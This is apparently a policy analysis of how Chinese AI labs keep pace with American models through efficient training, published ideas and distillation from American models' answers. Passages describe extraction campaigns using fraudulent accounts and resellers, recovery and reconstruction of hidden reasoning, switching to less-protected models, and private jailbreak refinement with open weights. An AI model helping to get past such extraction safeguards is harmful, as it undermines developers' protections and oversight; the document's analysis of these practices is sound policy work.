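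DeepSeek reduced this traffic by sending each token to at most four servers. Inside each server, chips passed the token on over links that carried 160 gigabytes a second. Even slowed for export, these links were about three times as fast as the connections between servers. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that each chip computed on one batch of text while exchanging results for another. Without this overlap, communication would have taken about as long as the arithmetic.

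Even so, the chips reached only about 23% of their theoretical speed. Through its engineering, DeepSeek got about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP out of each GPU-hour by Epoch's formula, about as much as Meta got from the unrestricted H100.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot have added since

| | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
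| Active weights | 37 billion (5.5%) | 49 billion (3.1%) | 104 billion (3.7%) |
| Experts used per layer | 8 of 256 | 6 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Record of earlier text | One compressed entry per token | One entry per 4 or per 128 tokens, plus the latest 128 tokens in full | A fixed-size record in 69 of 93 layers, compressed entries in the other 24 |

The newer models use an even smaller share of their weights, but the largest changes are in how they handle long texts. This matters for AI agents, which may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in one job. The attention layers of *DeepSeek-V4* mostly alternate between two methods. One merges every four tokens into one entry, and V4-Pro then uses only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other merges every 128 tokens and uses all the entries. On a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs,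 although it has more active weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a newer version of the same compressed attention.

DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a newer method of calculating how to adjust the weights, because it makes learning faster and more stable. DeepSeek also stored the experts' weights as 4-bit numbers. This saves memory but not time on existing chips, though DeepSeek says future hardware could run such arithmetic a third more efficiently.

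V4's communication schedule matters most for the export controls, because DeepSeek tested it on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. It splits the experts into small groups, so that a chip can start on one group while the tokens for the next are arriving. When running finished models, this was 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as a conventional schedule. DeepSeek also calculated how fast the links between chips have to be. If a token is a list of h numbers and an expert has width d, sending the token to the expert and back moves 3h bytes, and the expert performs 6hd FLOP. The links therefore don't slow a chip down as long as the chip performs at most 2d FLOP for every byte they can carry, or 6,144 FLOP per byte for V4-Pro.

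By that rule, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, needs links that carry about 160 gigabytes a second. Its links carry 2,000, so on paper they are more than fast enough for V4-Pro, and the chip is limited more by its arithmetic speed.

But very sparse models are hard to train. V3's training needed no restarts, while V4's prediction error jumped repeatedly, and going back to an earlier saved version helped only for a while. DeepSeek found two remedies but says it does not fully understand why they work.

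Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents two changes of its own. With the first, Kimi Delta Attention, most layers keep a record that stays the same size however long the text is, instead of storing an entry for each token. For each new token, the model looks up what the record already holds and writes in only the difference. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 such layers in K3's published configuration, roughly three for every layer that can still consult the whole text. The second change is Attention Residuals. Normally each layer receives the sum of everything the earlier layers produced, but according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, K3's layers can draw selectively on earlier ones.

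Moonshot says that these changes, together with a sparser design and better data, made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's a year earlier. K3 has about twice as many active weights as V4-Pro, so each token of training text takes about twice as much arithmetic. Moonshot seems to have used the efficiency gains to train a bigger model.

### Why a follower pays less

A follower spends less mainly because the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, but researchers disagree widely about how fast. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that the pre-training compute for a fixed ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho raised his estimate to a guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from two to 50. He also reports an objection that the 2024 paper treats all labs as equally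 good at any given time, which could have made its result up to nine times too high.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives much higher figures. Using Artificial Analysis's scores for models from 2023 to 2025, the researcher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each score level and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement was about 60-fold. The researcher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an interval from two to 200.

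The 60-fold figure is the less reliable of the two. Some levels have only a handful of models, and Ho notes that fitting lines to so few points can produce absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Closed models are also missing, because their developers don't publish training compute. If an efficient closed model reached a level first, the count starts from a later and perhaps less efficient one, such as xAI's Grok-3, and the fall looks steeper than it was. Removing Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16. Newer models may also be better tuned to the tests. Many of them also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to use, and this method counts only training.

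How long a shortage of chips should hold a lab back depends heavily on the rate chosen. The calculation that gave 14 months for a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute gives these times for a lab with a tenth.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time for a lab with a tenth of the compute to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 25 months |
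| 10-fold | Ho's later guess | 12 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months |

If costs fell 60-fold a year, that alone would explain the lag of six to eight months, but it would not show that Chinese labs could keep up that pace without American help. Some of the cheap later models in the data probably learned from stronger models' answers, so the higher rates already include some distillation. Ho also suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress, which would help followers because they can buy the data later for less.

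### How quickly ideas spread

A follower also saves by knowing what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners believed they could run once one had done it. Ho's first example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. His second is OpenAI's o1. Within months of its release, several labs built their own reasoning models, some with several times less training compute. DeepSeek's R1 took four months, and Epoch estimates that it used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

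R1 shows that a lab can work out a secret method quickly without the weights, but not that any lab could have done so. Epoch AI noted at the time that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients during 2024 and that reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base model. DeepSeek had just finished such a model, so the four months cover only the last step of the work.

Published ideas spread more easily. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict two tokens ahead, an idea from a 2024 paper by Meta researchers. One of its two fixes for V4's unstable training, capping extreme values inside the network, came from a 2025 OpenAI publication. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, Moonshot showed that it worked on very large models, and DeepSeek then adopted it. Labs also share software. Moonshot wrote code to run Kimi Delta Attention in vLLM, an open-source program for running models,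 and Z.ai thanks vLLM's developers in *GLM-5* (2026).

Even a published method may depend on conditions that are easy to miss. *Dion3* (2026) reports that Moonshot succeeded with Muon partly because the standard training software of the time happened to store data in a way that suited it. Later versions of the software dropped that arrangement. Moonshot's design also kept most of the model's blocks of weights small, which made Muon's extra calculations manageable. A lab with a different design would need to run some experiments of its own to solve these problems again.

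Chinese ideas spread just as freely, and American labs can read the papers that describe them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the model's developers adopted Kimi Delta Attention after testing it on small models against the method in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Kimi Delta Attention improved mathematics scores by two to six percentage points.

### Whether ingenuity can make up for chips

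Ho mainly argues in an April 2026 essay that efficiency closes the compute gap only if it helps the poorer labs much more. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. If both sides use the same efficiency technique, he writes, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap".

Ho doubts that it does. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so richer labs can test more ideas. They can also pay researchers more. Junior scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Many of the most important inventions, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Copying helps both sides, but even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of its release would need about three months for a new training run.

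Some inventions also help labs with more compute the most. Ho cites an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Real training runs are millions of times larger, so the exact gain at that scale can only be guessed. But if the gains from other inventions also grow with scale, a lab with bigger training runs benefits more from each invention.

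One counterargument is that scarcity forces invention. Ho partly agrees, because labs short of compute have more reason to gamble on methods that might save a lot of it, while a failed experiment on an enormous run costs a rich lab far more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that commentators credited R1's low cost partly to ingenuity under the export controls. V3's communication schedule supports the argument, since DeepSeek would have had less reason to develop it with faster chips.

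There is less evidence that scarcity has put Chinese labs ahead in efficiency. In early 2025, shortly after R1, Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software. Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain in a year is no faster than the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found for the whole field, though the two measures are not quite the same. Kimi K3 launched at $15 per million output tokens, about seven times R1's price. V3's large savings were real, but its methods are public, and a lab with more chips can use them to train a larger model.

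American labs now say little about how they train their models, so outsiders can't check how many of these methods they have adopted. Chinese labs have an efficiency advantage only if American labs have neither adopted the methods nor already had something as good, and American labs could adopt them at any time.

Ho concludes that labs with less compute probably can't make up for a tenfold gap and compete at the frontier, though he doesn't rule it out. But the futility argument only requires Chinese labs to stay a few months behind. That doesn't require closing the compute gap, as long as it stops growing. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is 14 months behind, and one with a fiftieth is 20 months behind. Ho expects American data centre construction to widen the compute gap in the near term, and Tang Jie of Z.ai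 has said that the gap in AI may already be growing. Labs with more compute may also pull ahead by using their models for research, though labs with less can do this too. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the work of speeding up the code that runs on its chips.

Falling costs and published ideas explain how Chinese labs can follow at all, but probably not why they follow so closely with so few chips. Of the methods Ho considers, distillation favors followers the most, because the lab with the strongest model has no better model to copy. He guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, which is about as much as remains unexplained.

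## Training on the answers of American models

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, probably explains much of the Chinese labs' progress that chips and efficient training do not. To distil an American model, a lab needs nothing from the developer except a way to send the model requests.

Much distillation is legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. CNAS (2026) also mentions that the Allen Institute for AI, an American developer, used distillation techniques for its open model Olmo 3. The dispute is about labs that copy a competitor's model against its terms of service.

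### Why a follower wants the answers

American labs now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to an Economist article that Hindustan Times republished. Reinforcement learning is wasteful because only the successful attempts are worth imitating. If a model solves a hard problem once in 500 attempts, its developer must run all 500 to get one worth learning from. A rival who gives the finished model the same problem may get a good solution on the first try and can train on it.

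According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data a distiller can collect, because they show a student model how to reach the answer. American labs now hide most of that reasoning from their customers, so distillers work hard to recover it.

Labs can also use a stronger model to grade answers, and they ask such models for tens of thousands of new tasks to train their own models on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which supplies the reward signal for reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the more routine uses matter most. The newsletter's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation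 as fairly benign processing, in which a lab uses a strong model to clean up and refine data it already has. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert adds that imitation matters most for seeding reasoning behaviour before reinforcement learning begins.

Buying answers has not always been much cheaper than doing the training. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. At the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for o1's output, those tokens would cost $240,000, compared with the $294,000 DeepSeek reported for R1's reasoning training. The saving should be larger now that leading labs' reinforcement learning takes much more computing power.

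### What R1 taught smaller models

DeepSeek ran the best-documented test of training one model on another's answers. It used answers from its own model, R1, to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, with AIME the harder, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
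|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-weight model has a fifth of R1's active weights and scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH, but only 70% as high on AIME. The smallest model still does well on MATH, but it scores 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%.

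The table shows what the student models could do only after training, so it doesn't show how much they improved. The Economist reports that one small model rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model.

Ho uses such results to estimate how much compute distillation saves. A distilled Qwen model needs several times less pre-training compute than an ordinary one to reach the same GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less to reach the same MATH score. Because the estimates vary so much between tests, he distrusts them and looks for cases that cover more benchmarks. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so sixfold is an upper bound on distillation's effect. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times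 fewer weights than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Ho concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold.

The Qwen results mostly show how small a student model can be, and Chinese labs at the frontier don't need small models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, nearly three times as many as R1. Ho's other caveats apply more directly to these labs. Distilled models tend to do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, which fits the weak results of some Chinese models on private benchmarks. A lab still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works across many kinds of task. The leading labs can also keep their best models private, so followers can't train on those models' answers.

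### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February it said three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often through resellers, for more than 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers). Further reports followed in June and September.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February |
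| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | June (covers April to June) |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | September (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | September (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | September (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | September (June and July) |

The four September figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and add up to about 190 million. Reports differ on how many companies were involved. The Economist counts five firms and more than 180 million messages over five months, while Infobae names at least seven labs, including Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

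In February, Anthropic said it had identified the labs by matching internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to each request. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

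The two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports the June figure of 28.8 million exchanges, from a letter to two senators. Reaching 151 million by the end of July would have taken about six weeks at the peak rate of almost three million exchanges a day. Either the traffic stayed near its peak throughout, or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed in June. The second seems more likely, and it suggests that these totals depend a lot on how thoroughly Anthropic searched.

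Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to fine-tune three generations of Qwen, from 3.5 to 3.7. It also says Alibaba's engineers used Claude to build training software and research model designs. That is ordinary use of a coding assistant, though Anthropic doesn't sell its service in China. Blocking distillation alone wouldn't stop such use.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. According to The Tribune, one request came from someone linked to the Chinese army who wanted surveillance footage analysed. If the accusation is true, Chinese companies sent their users' data to an American competitor, and Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) put this in its headline.

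OpenAI was more cautious. At the end of September it described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which began on 1 July and ended by 28 July, when OpenAI had shut it down. It linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026), could not tell whether all the operators belonged together. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the data helped train Kimi K3. That is unlikely for most of the data, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and the campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, with up to 16,000 requests of one type. Whatever Moonshot collected at the peak could only have gone into later models, such as K3.1 Pro.

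The US government has made the broadest claim. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six named Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

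All these accusers have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with the companies it names and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation, and outsiders can't inspect its account data. Reuters found evidence that doesn't depend on any American lab in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers collecting answers and code from American models, and companies selling software that automates the process. They establish that the practice is common in China. But much of it concerns small models for industry, so the documents are weaker evidence of how much the leading labs relied on Claude for their flagship models.

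Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Lambert attributes this to training on those models' outputs, since a model learns to repeat phrases that appear often in its training data. Such outputs have also spread across the public web, so the mistake is weak evidence that a developer deliberately trained on them.

### Replies from China, and ByteDance's ban

China's commerce ministry said that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, Caixin reported. Several leading Chinese labs dispute that their gains came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Other Chinese replies defend the practice. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no commitments. On 1 August the Communist Party's theory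 journal, *Qiushi*, presented distillation as a way to keep AI development open to everyone. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a "widely accepted industry technique". Few Chinese researchers consider it unethical, The Economist says, because American labs built their own models from text they took from the internet for free.

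ByteDance, by contrast, has restricted the practice. In July, Zhang Yiming banned distilling other companies' models, and The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. But AI Under Heaven points out that ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models in 2023, after training on OpenAI's products, so its slower progress is hard to interpret. If staff obeyed the earlier rule, the July ban changed little, and ByteDance's weaker position reflects three years without the answers of American models. If they ignored it, only the results since July are informative, and those cover too short a period to show much.

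Zhang accepts that ByteDance will fall behind for now, and the company's other businesses can fund its AI work in the meantime. Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable source of money. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a shortage of chips and good data led some labs to turn to Claude "just to be fast".

### How many months distillation is worth

The most cited estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the computing power of the leading American labs, which is about 16 times that of the leading Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have historically risen with compute, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind. It then estimates, from experiments such as those with R1, that distillation recovers about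 six and a half of those months. This leaves a lag of six and a half months, the same as the observed gap that 80,000 Hours reports.

The 13 months depend on the compute ratio and on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. IFP's figures imply a fall of about 13-fold a year under the catch-up formula, log(ratio) / log(annual fall), which is near the middle of published estimates. The ratio is also uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1.

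| Annual fall in compute needed | Lag at 16 to 1 | Lag at 6.4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 months | 20 months |
| 10-fold | 14 months | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 5 months |

Subtracting Epoch AI's average measured lag of seven months leaves an unexplained part, ranging from 23 months to below zero, for distillation and every other advantage of following. The extremes are the least believable, because no one claims that distillation saves two years and the 60-fold rate rests on little data. RAND's ratio is a year and a half old and compares whole countries, including the chips that serve customers, so the 16-fold ratio between top labs is probably more relevant to training. Even so, replacing IFP's assumptions with a tenfold fall and RAND's ratio cuts the unexplained part from about six months to three.

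IFP has less evidence for its second step. By the same formula, halving the lag means reducing the compute ratio to its square root, from 16 to 4. IFP's estimate therefore implies that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, which agrees with Ho's "several-fold". But both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so their agreement adds little evidence. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning in those experiments, whereas Chinese labs have to work with American models whose reasoning is hidden.

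Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a lower estimate. According to The Economist, he thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's author gives a higher estimate than IFP because he counts everything followers gain from drafting, including cheaper training data. Cutting off access to Claude wouldn't remove those other gains.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that synthetic data from frontier models gives a new model's reasoning a very good start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing it would not slow the labs substantially. Anthropic's own figures give this view some support. Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, and MiniMax had by far the most in February, yet Moonshot had the strongest Chinese model of the summer. Data quality and each lab's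 own training evidently matter a lot.

The history of the lag, however, suggests that distillation helped. Chinese labs took 14 months to match GPT-4, about what compute alone would predict, but only eight or nine months to match o3 and GPT-5. In between, American labs moved to reinforcement learning, whose results are unusually easy to learn from a model's answers, and the extraction that the American agencies describe began in late 2024. Chinese labs also improved in many other ways over those two years, so the timing is only suggestive. Distillation seems to be worth three to seven months, with the low end more likely if Chinese engineering deserves more credit than IFP gives it.

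### What the countermeasures have done

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the data lost to distillers by about 90% to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic keeps reasoning from moving between conversations and accounts, screens requests for attempts to extract it, and bans offenders, sometimes within two hours. Since 24 September, it has charged for some of the requests it blocks. OpenAI says that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

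Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the 99% figure comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will last. No company can count the extraction it fails to detect. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, but the defences have forced some developers to rewrite their software, and The Economist says they may cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue.

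Even a 99% cut in exchanges might leave a useful number. One per cent of the 190 million in the September report is 1.9 million, more than twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to teach its small model. The cut could still hurt, because matching a frontier model takes far more data than that and many exchanges contain no reasoning worth copying.

Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. It works well for mathematics problems, where the customer sees only a final number. But when Claude writes software, its file edits and commands have to reach the customer's machine. A Chinese lab can collect those actions, run tests to see which ones worked, and train on the successful ones. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs appear to have borrowed most in coding, and that they are closest to the American labs there. It also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct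 plausible reasoning from a question, the answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions.

Distillers can also switch to less protected models. Infobae reports that Z.ai first targeted the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 when Fable proved too hard. People familiar with Moonshot say it has moved on to Google's and Meta's models. So a lab that defends its model well protects that model's lead, but Chinese labs can keep learning from the least protected American model that is still better than their own, though they would then trail that model instead of the best one.

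The defences may already have contributed to the autumn's late releases. If they hold, they could also push more Chinese labs to build up their own reinforcement learning, as ByteDance is doing. The Economist suggests that American labs might come to regret this, since a rival can overtake them only if it learns to work without copying.

### Answers without weights

None of these companies needed American weights, though they would have for the original, strict form of distillation. In that method, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model gives to all the possible answers, which carry more information than the one answer it prints. Quanta Magazine explains that this requires access to the inside of the teacher, so outsiders can't secretly apply it to a closed model. Chinese labs use the printed answers instead because American companies sell them to anyone they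 don't recognise as a distiller.

The short Chinese lag is poor evidence that keeping weights secret is futile. Throughout the period, American labs withheld their models' weights but sold access to the answers, which were used for distillation. If distillation shortens the lag by three to seven months, Chinese labs would trail by about ten to 14 months without it, instead of seven.

Anthropic can hide Claude's reasoning, ban an account or charge for a blocked request only because it has kept the weights private. If it had published them, a lab distilling Claude could have generated as many answers as its chips allowed, with the full reasoning, and Anthropic could not have counted them.

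## What American weights would add

How long China takes to match an American model's abilities depends on how much Americans withhold. Labs can keep the weights private but sell access to the model's outputs, restrict those outputs too, or delay the model's release, and Washington can also cut off chips. Estimates of the delay exist for each policy, and the longest comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China.

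| American policy | Delay before China has the same ability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publish weights at release | Days or weeks | The time it takes to install the model |
| Withhold weights, sell answers | 6 to 8 months | Measured lag |
| Withhold weights, stop distillation | About 10 to 14 months | Measured lag plus the estimated value of distillation |
| Give Chinese labs nothing to follow | 13 to 14 months | ChinaTalk's estimate |
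| Stop distillation, smuggling and renting of chips | 12 to 24 months | Anthropic's projection for 2028 |

Direct measurements exist only for the second row, because it alone describes what American labs have mostly done. The three rows below it agree partly because they share much of their reasoning.

For the first row, a Chinese lab needs chips and a little engineering. One copy of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro fills about 35 H100s and can serve many users at once. A thousand copies would take 35,000 H100s, about 1.3% of the roughly 2.7 million H100-equivalents that analysts think China can use. Chinese companies would struggle to offer the model to hundreds of millions of people, as they do with their own, but a ministry or an army would need fewer copies.

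The second row shows when China has a comparable model of its own. Some Chinese users reach closed American models much sooner. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to Claude through proxies abroad. Some stations also sell their customers' requests and Claude's answers as training data. But the American company can read the requests and block access, so the Chinese state can't safely use this route for anything secret or essential.

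The third row adds three to seven months for distillation. Moonshot would dispute adding that time in its own case. According to The Business Times, it told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

The fourth row largely repeats the third, because it starts from IFP's estimate and adds an allowance for other help, such as cheaper training data. No policy could remove all of that help, since researchers publish papers and change jobs. The ChinaTalk piece also uses the figure to argue that the US could slow its AI development without losing its lead. That argument is easier to believe if China depends heavily on American work.

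In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), who want American companies to slow down, make a similar argument. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage and the use of American models in research. They focus mostly on distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

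### Holding models back before release

ChinaTalk also considers a policy that withholds the answers only temporarily. Labs would keep building models but would test each one for longer before releasing it. By the author's figures, an American lab now keeps a finished model to itself for about two months. A Chinese lab matches it seven months after the release, or roughly nine months after the American lab finished it.

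Suppose American labs started holding every model for six months longer before release. If Chinese labs depended entirely on American releases, their progress would also slip by six months, and the gap between the two sides' private capabilities would grow from nine months to 15. If they didn't depend on American releases at all, the gap would stay at nine months, and they would match each American model one month after its release.

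ChinaTalk expects an outcome nearer the first case, in which release delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it. Estimates of how much distillation helps suggest something in between. Chinese models would then look closer to the American models on sale, even as the lead of the unreleased American models grew. American labs would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese labs. The American labs could still use their unreleased models for their own research.

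### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two versions of 2028. In the one Anthropic prefers, the United States has closed the routes to smuggled and rented chips, tightened the controls on chipmaking tools and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so an ability that American labs release in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. In the other, the loopholes stay open and China remains a few months behind. Anthropic says the longer lead "may be possible" but doesn't show how it arrived at the 12-to-24-month range.

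The paper cites a study estimating that the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. By the catch-up formula, log(ratio) / log(annual fall), an 11-fold advantage gives a lead of 12 months if the compute needed for a given ability falls 11-fold a year, and 24 months if it falls only 3.3-fold. Published estimates of the annual fall run from threefold to 60-fold, so Anthropic's range is plausible but towards the slower end.

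Starting from ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months gives a similar answer. Smuggled and rented chips supply more than half of China's computing power. Losing half would add 12 × log 2 / log 10 = 3.6 months if the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, or six months if it falls fourfold. The total would be about 17 to 20 months.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years. But it says China could keep the gap that small with the help of smuggled chips and stolen advances, and would otherwise be four or five years behind. Epoch AI measured an average lag of only seven months for 2023 to 2025, when smuggling and distillation were going on. Estimates of this kind can therefore be too high, and Anthropic's may be as well.

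Anthropic's commercial interest in stopping distillation is a reason for caution about this forecast too. The forecast also assumes that enforcement works, but enforcement has been unreliable so far. On the other hand, Anthropic expects a lead in chips to compound. If that effect is strong, a formula based on past trends would understate the lead.

Publishing the weights would undo most of these policies. Only chip controls would remain partly effective, because they would still limit how widely China could run the model and how much further it could train it.

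### What weights give beyond answers

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that adversaries can use an open model even if they lack the resources to design one. The developer can't control who has the model or how they change it.

Customers can adapt some closed models too, but only within limits. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, OpenAI lets customers train ChatGPT further through its API. OpenAI bars some kinds of training material and requires customers to keep their data on its servers. People who downloaded Meta's Llama could train away its safeguards, even where this plausibly broke the licence. A Chinese military laboratory might care less about removing safeguards than about keeping its data off American computers.

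Holders of the weights can also see the model's design, including the number and size of its layers, which American labs now rarely disclose. They can read the probability the model gives to every possible next token and calculate how each change to the input affects the output. Researchers can use this information to find flaws, and attackers can use it to develop and refine a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, in private before trying it on the company's own service.

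Having the weights would make distillation easier, but Chinese labs would have to run the model on their own chips. CNAS notes that distilling through an API uses American servers to generate the data, which saves Chinese labs' limited compute. That saving is probably small. When DeepSeek trained R1, generating examples took 5,000 GPU-hours, about 3% of the total. Matching a current frontier model would take much more data, though training the student would also take more compute.

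CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer's model. So even a lab that Anthropic or OpenAI blocks can get some of the benefit. If American weights were published, every lab could skip this step and work from the American model directly.

A Chinese lab couldn't repeat the original training from the weights alone, because the weights don't include the training code or the failed experiments that led to the final recipe.

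### Whether a release would speed up the next Chinese model

Suppose an American lab publishes the weights of one model and keeps its later models secret. Chinese labs have the same chips as before, so the date when they could train an equally good model from scratch hardly changes. In this simple case, the release gives China a better model for about seven months and little after that. If American labs published the weights of every model, China's lag would stay near zero.

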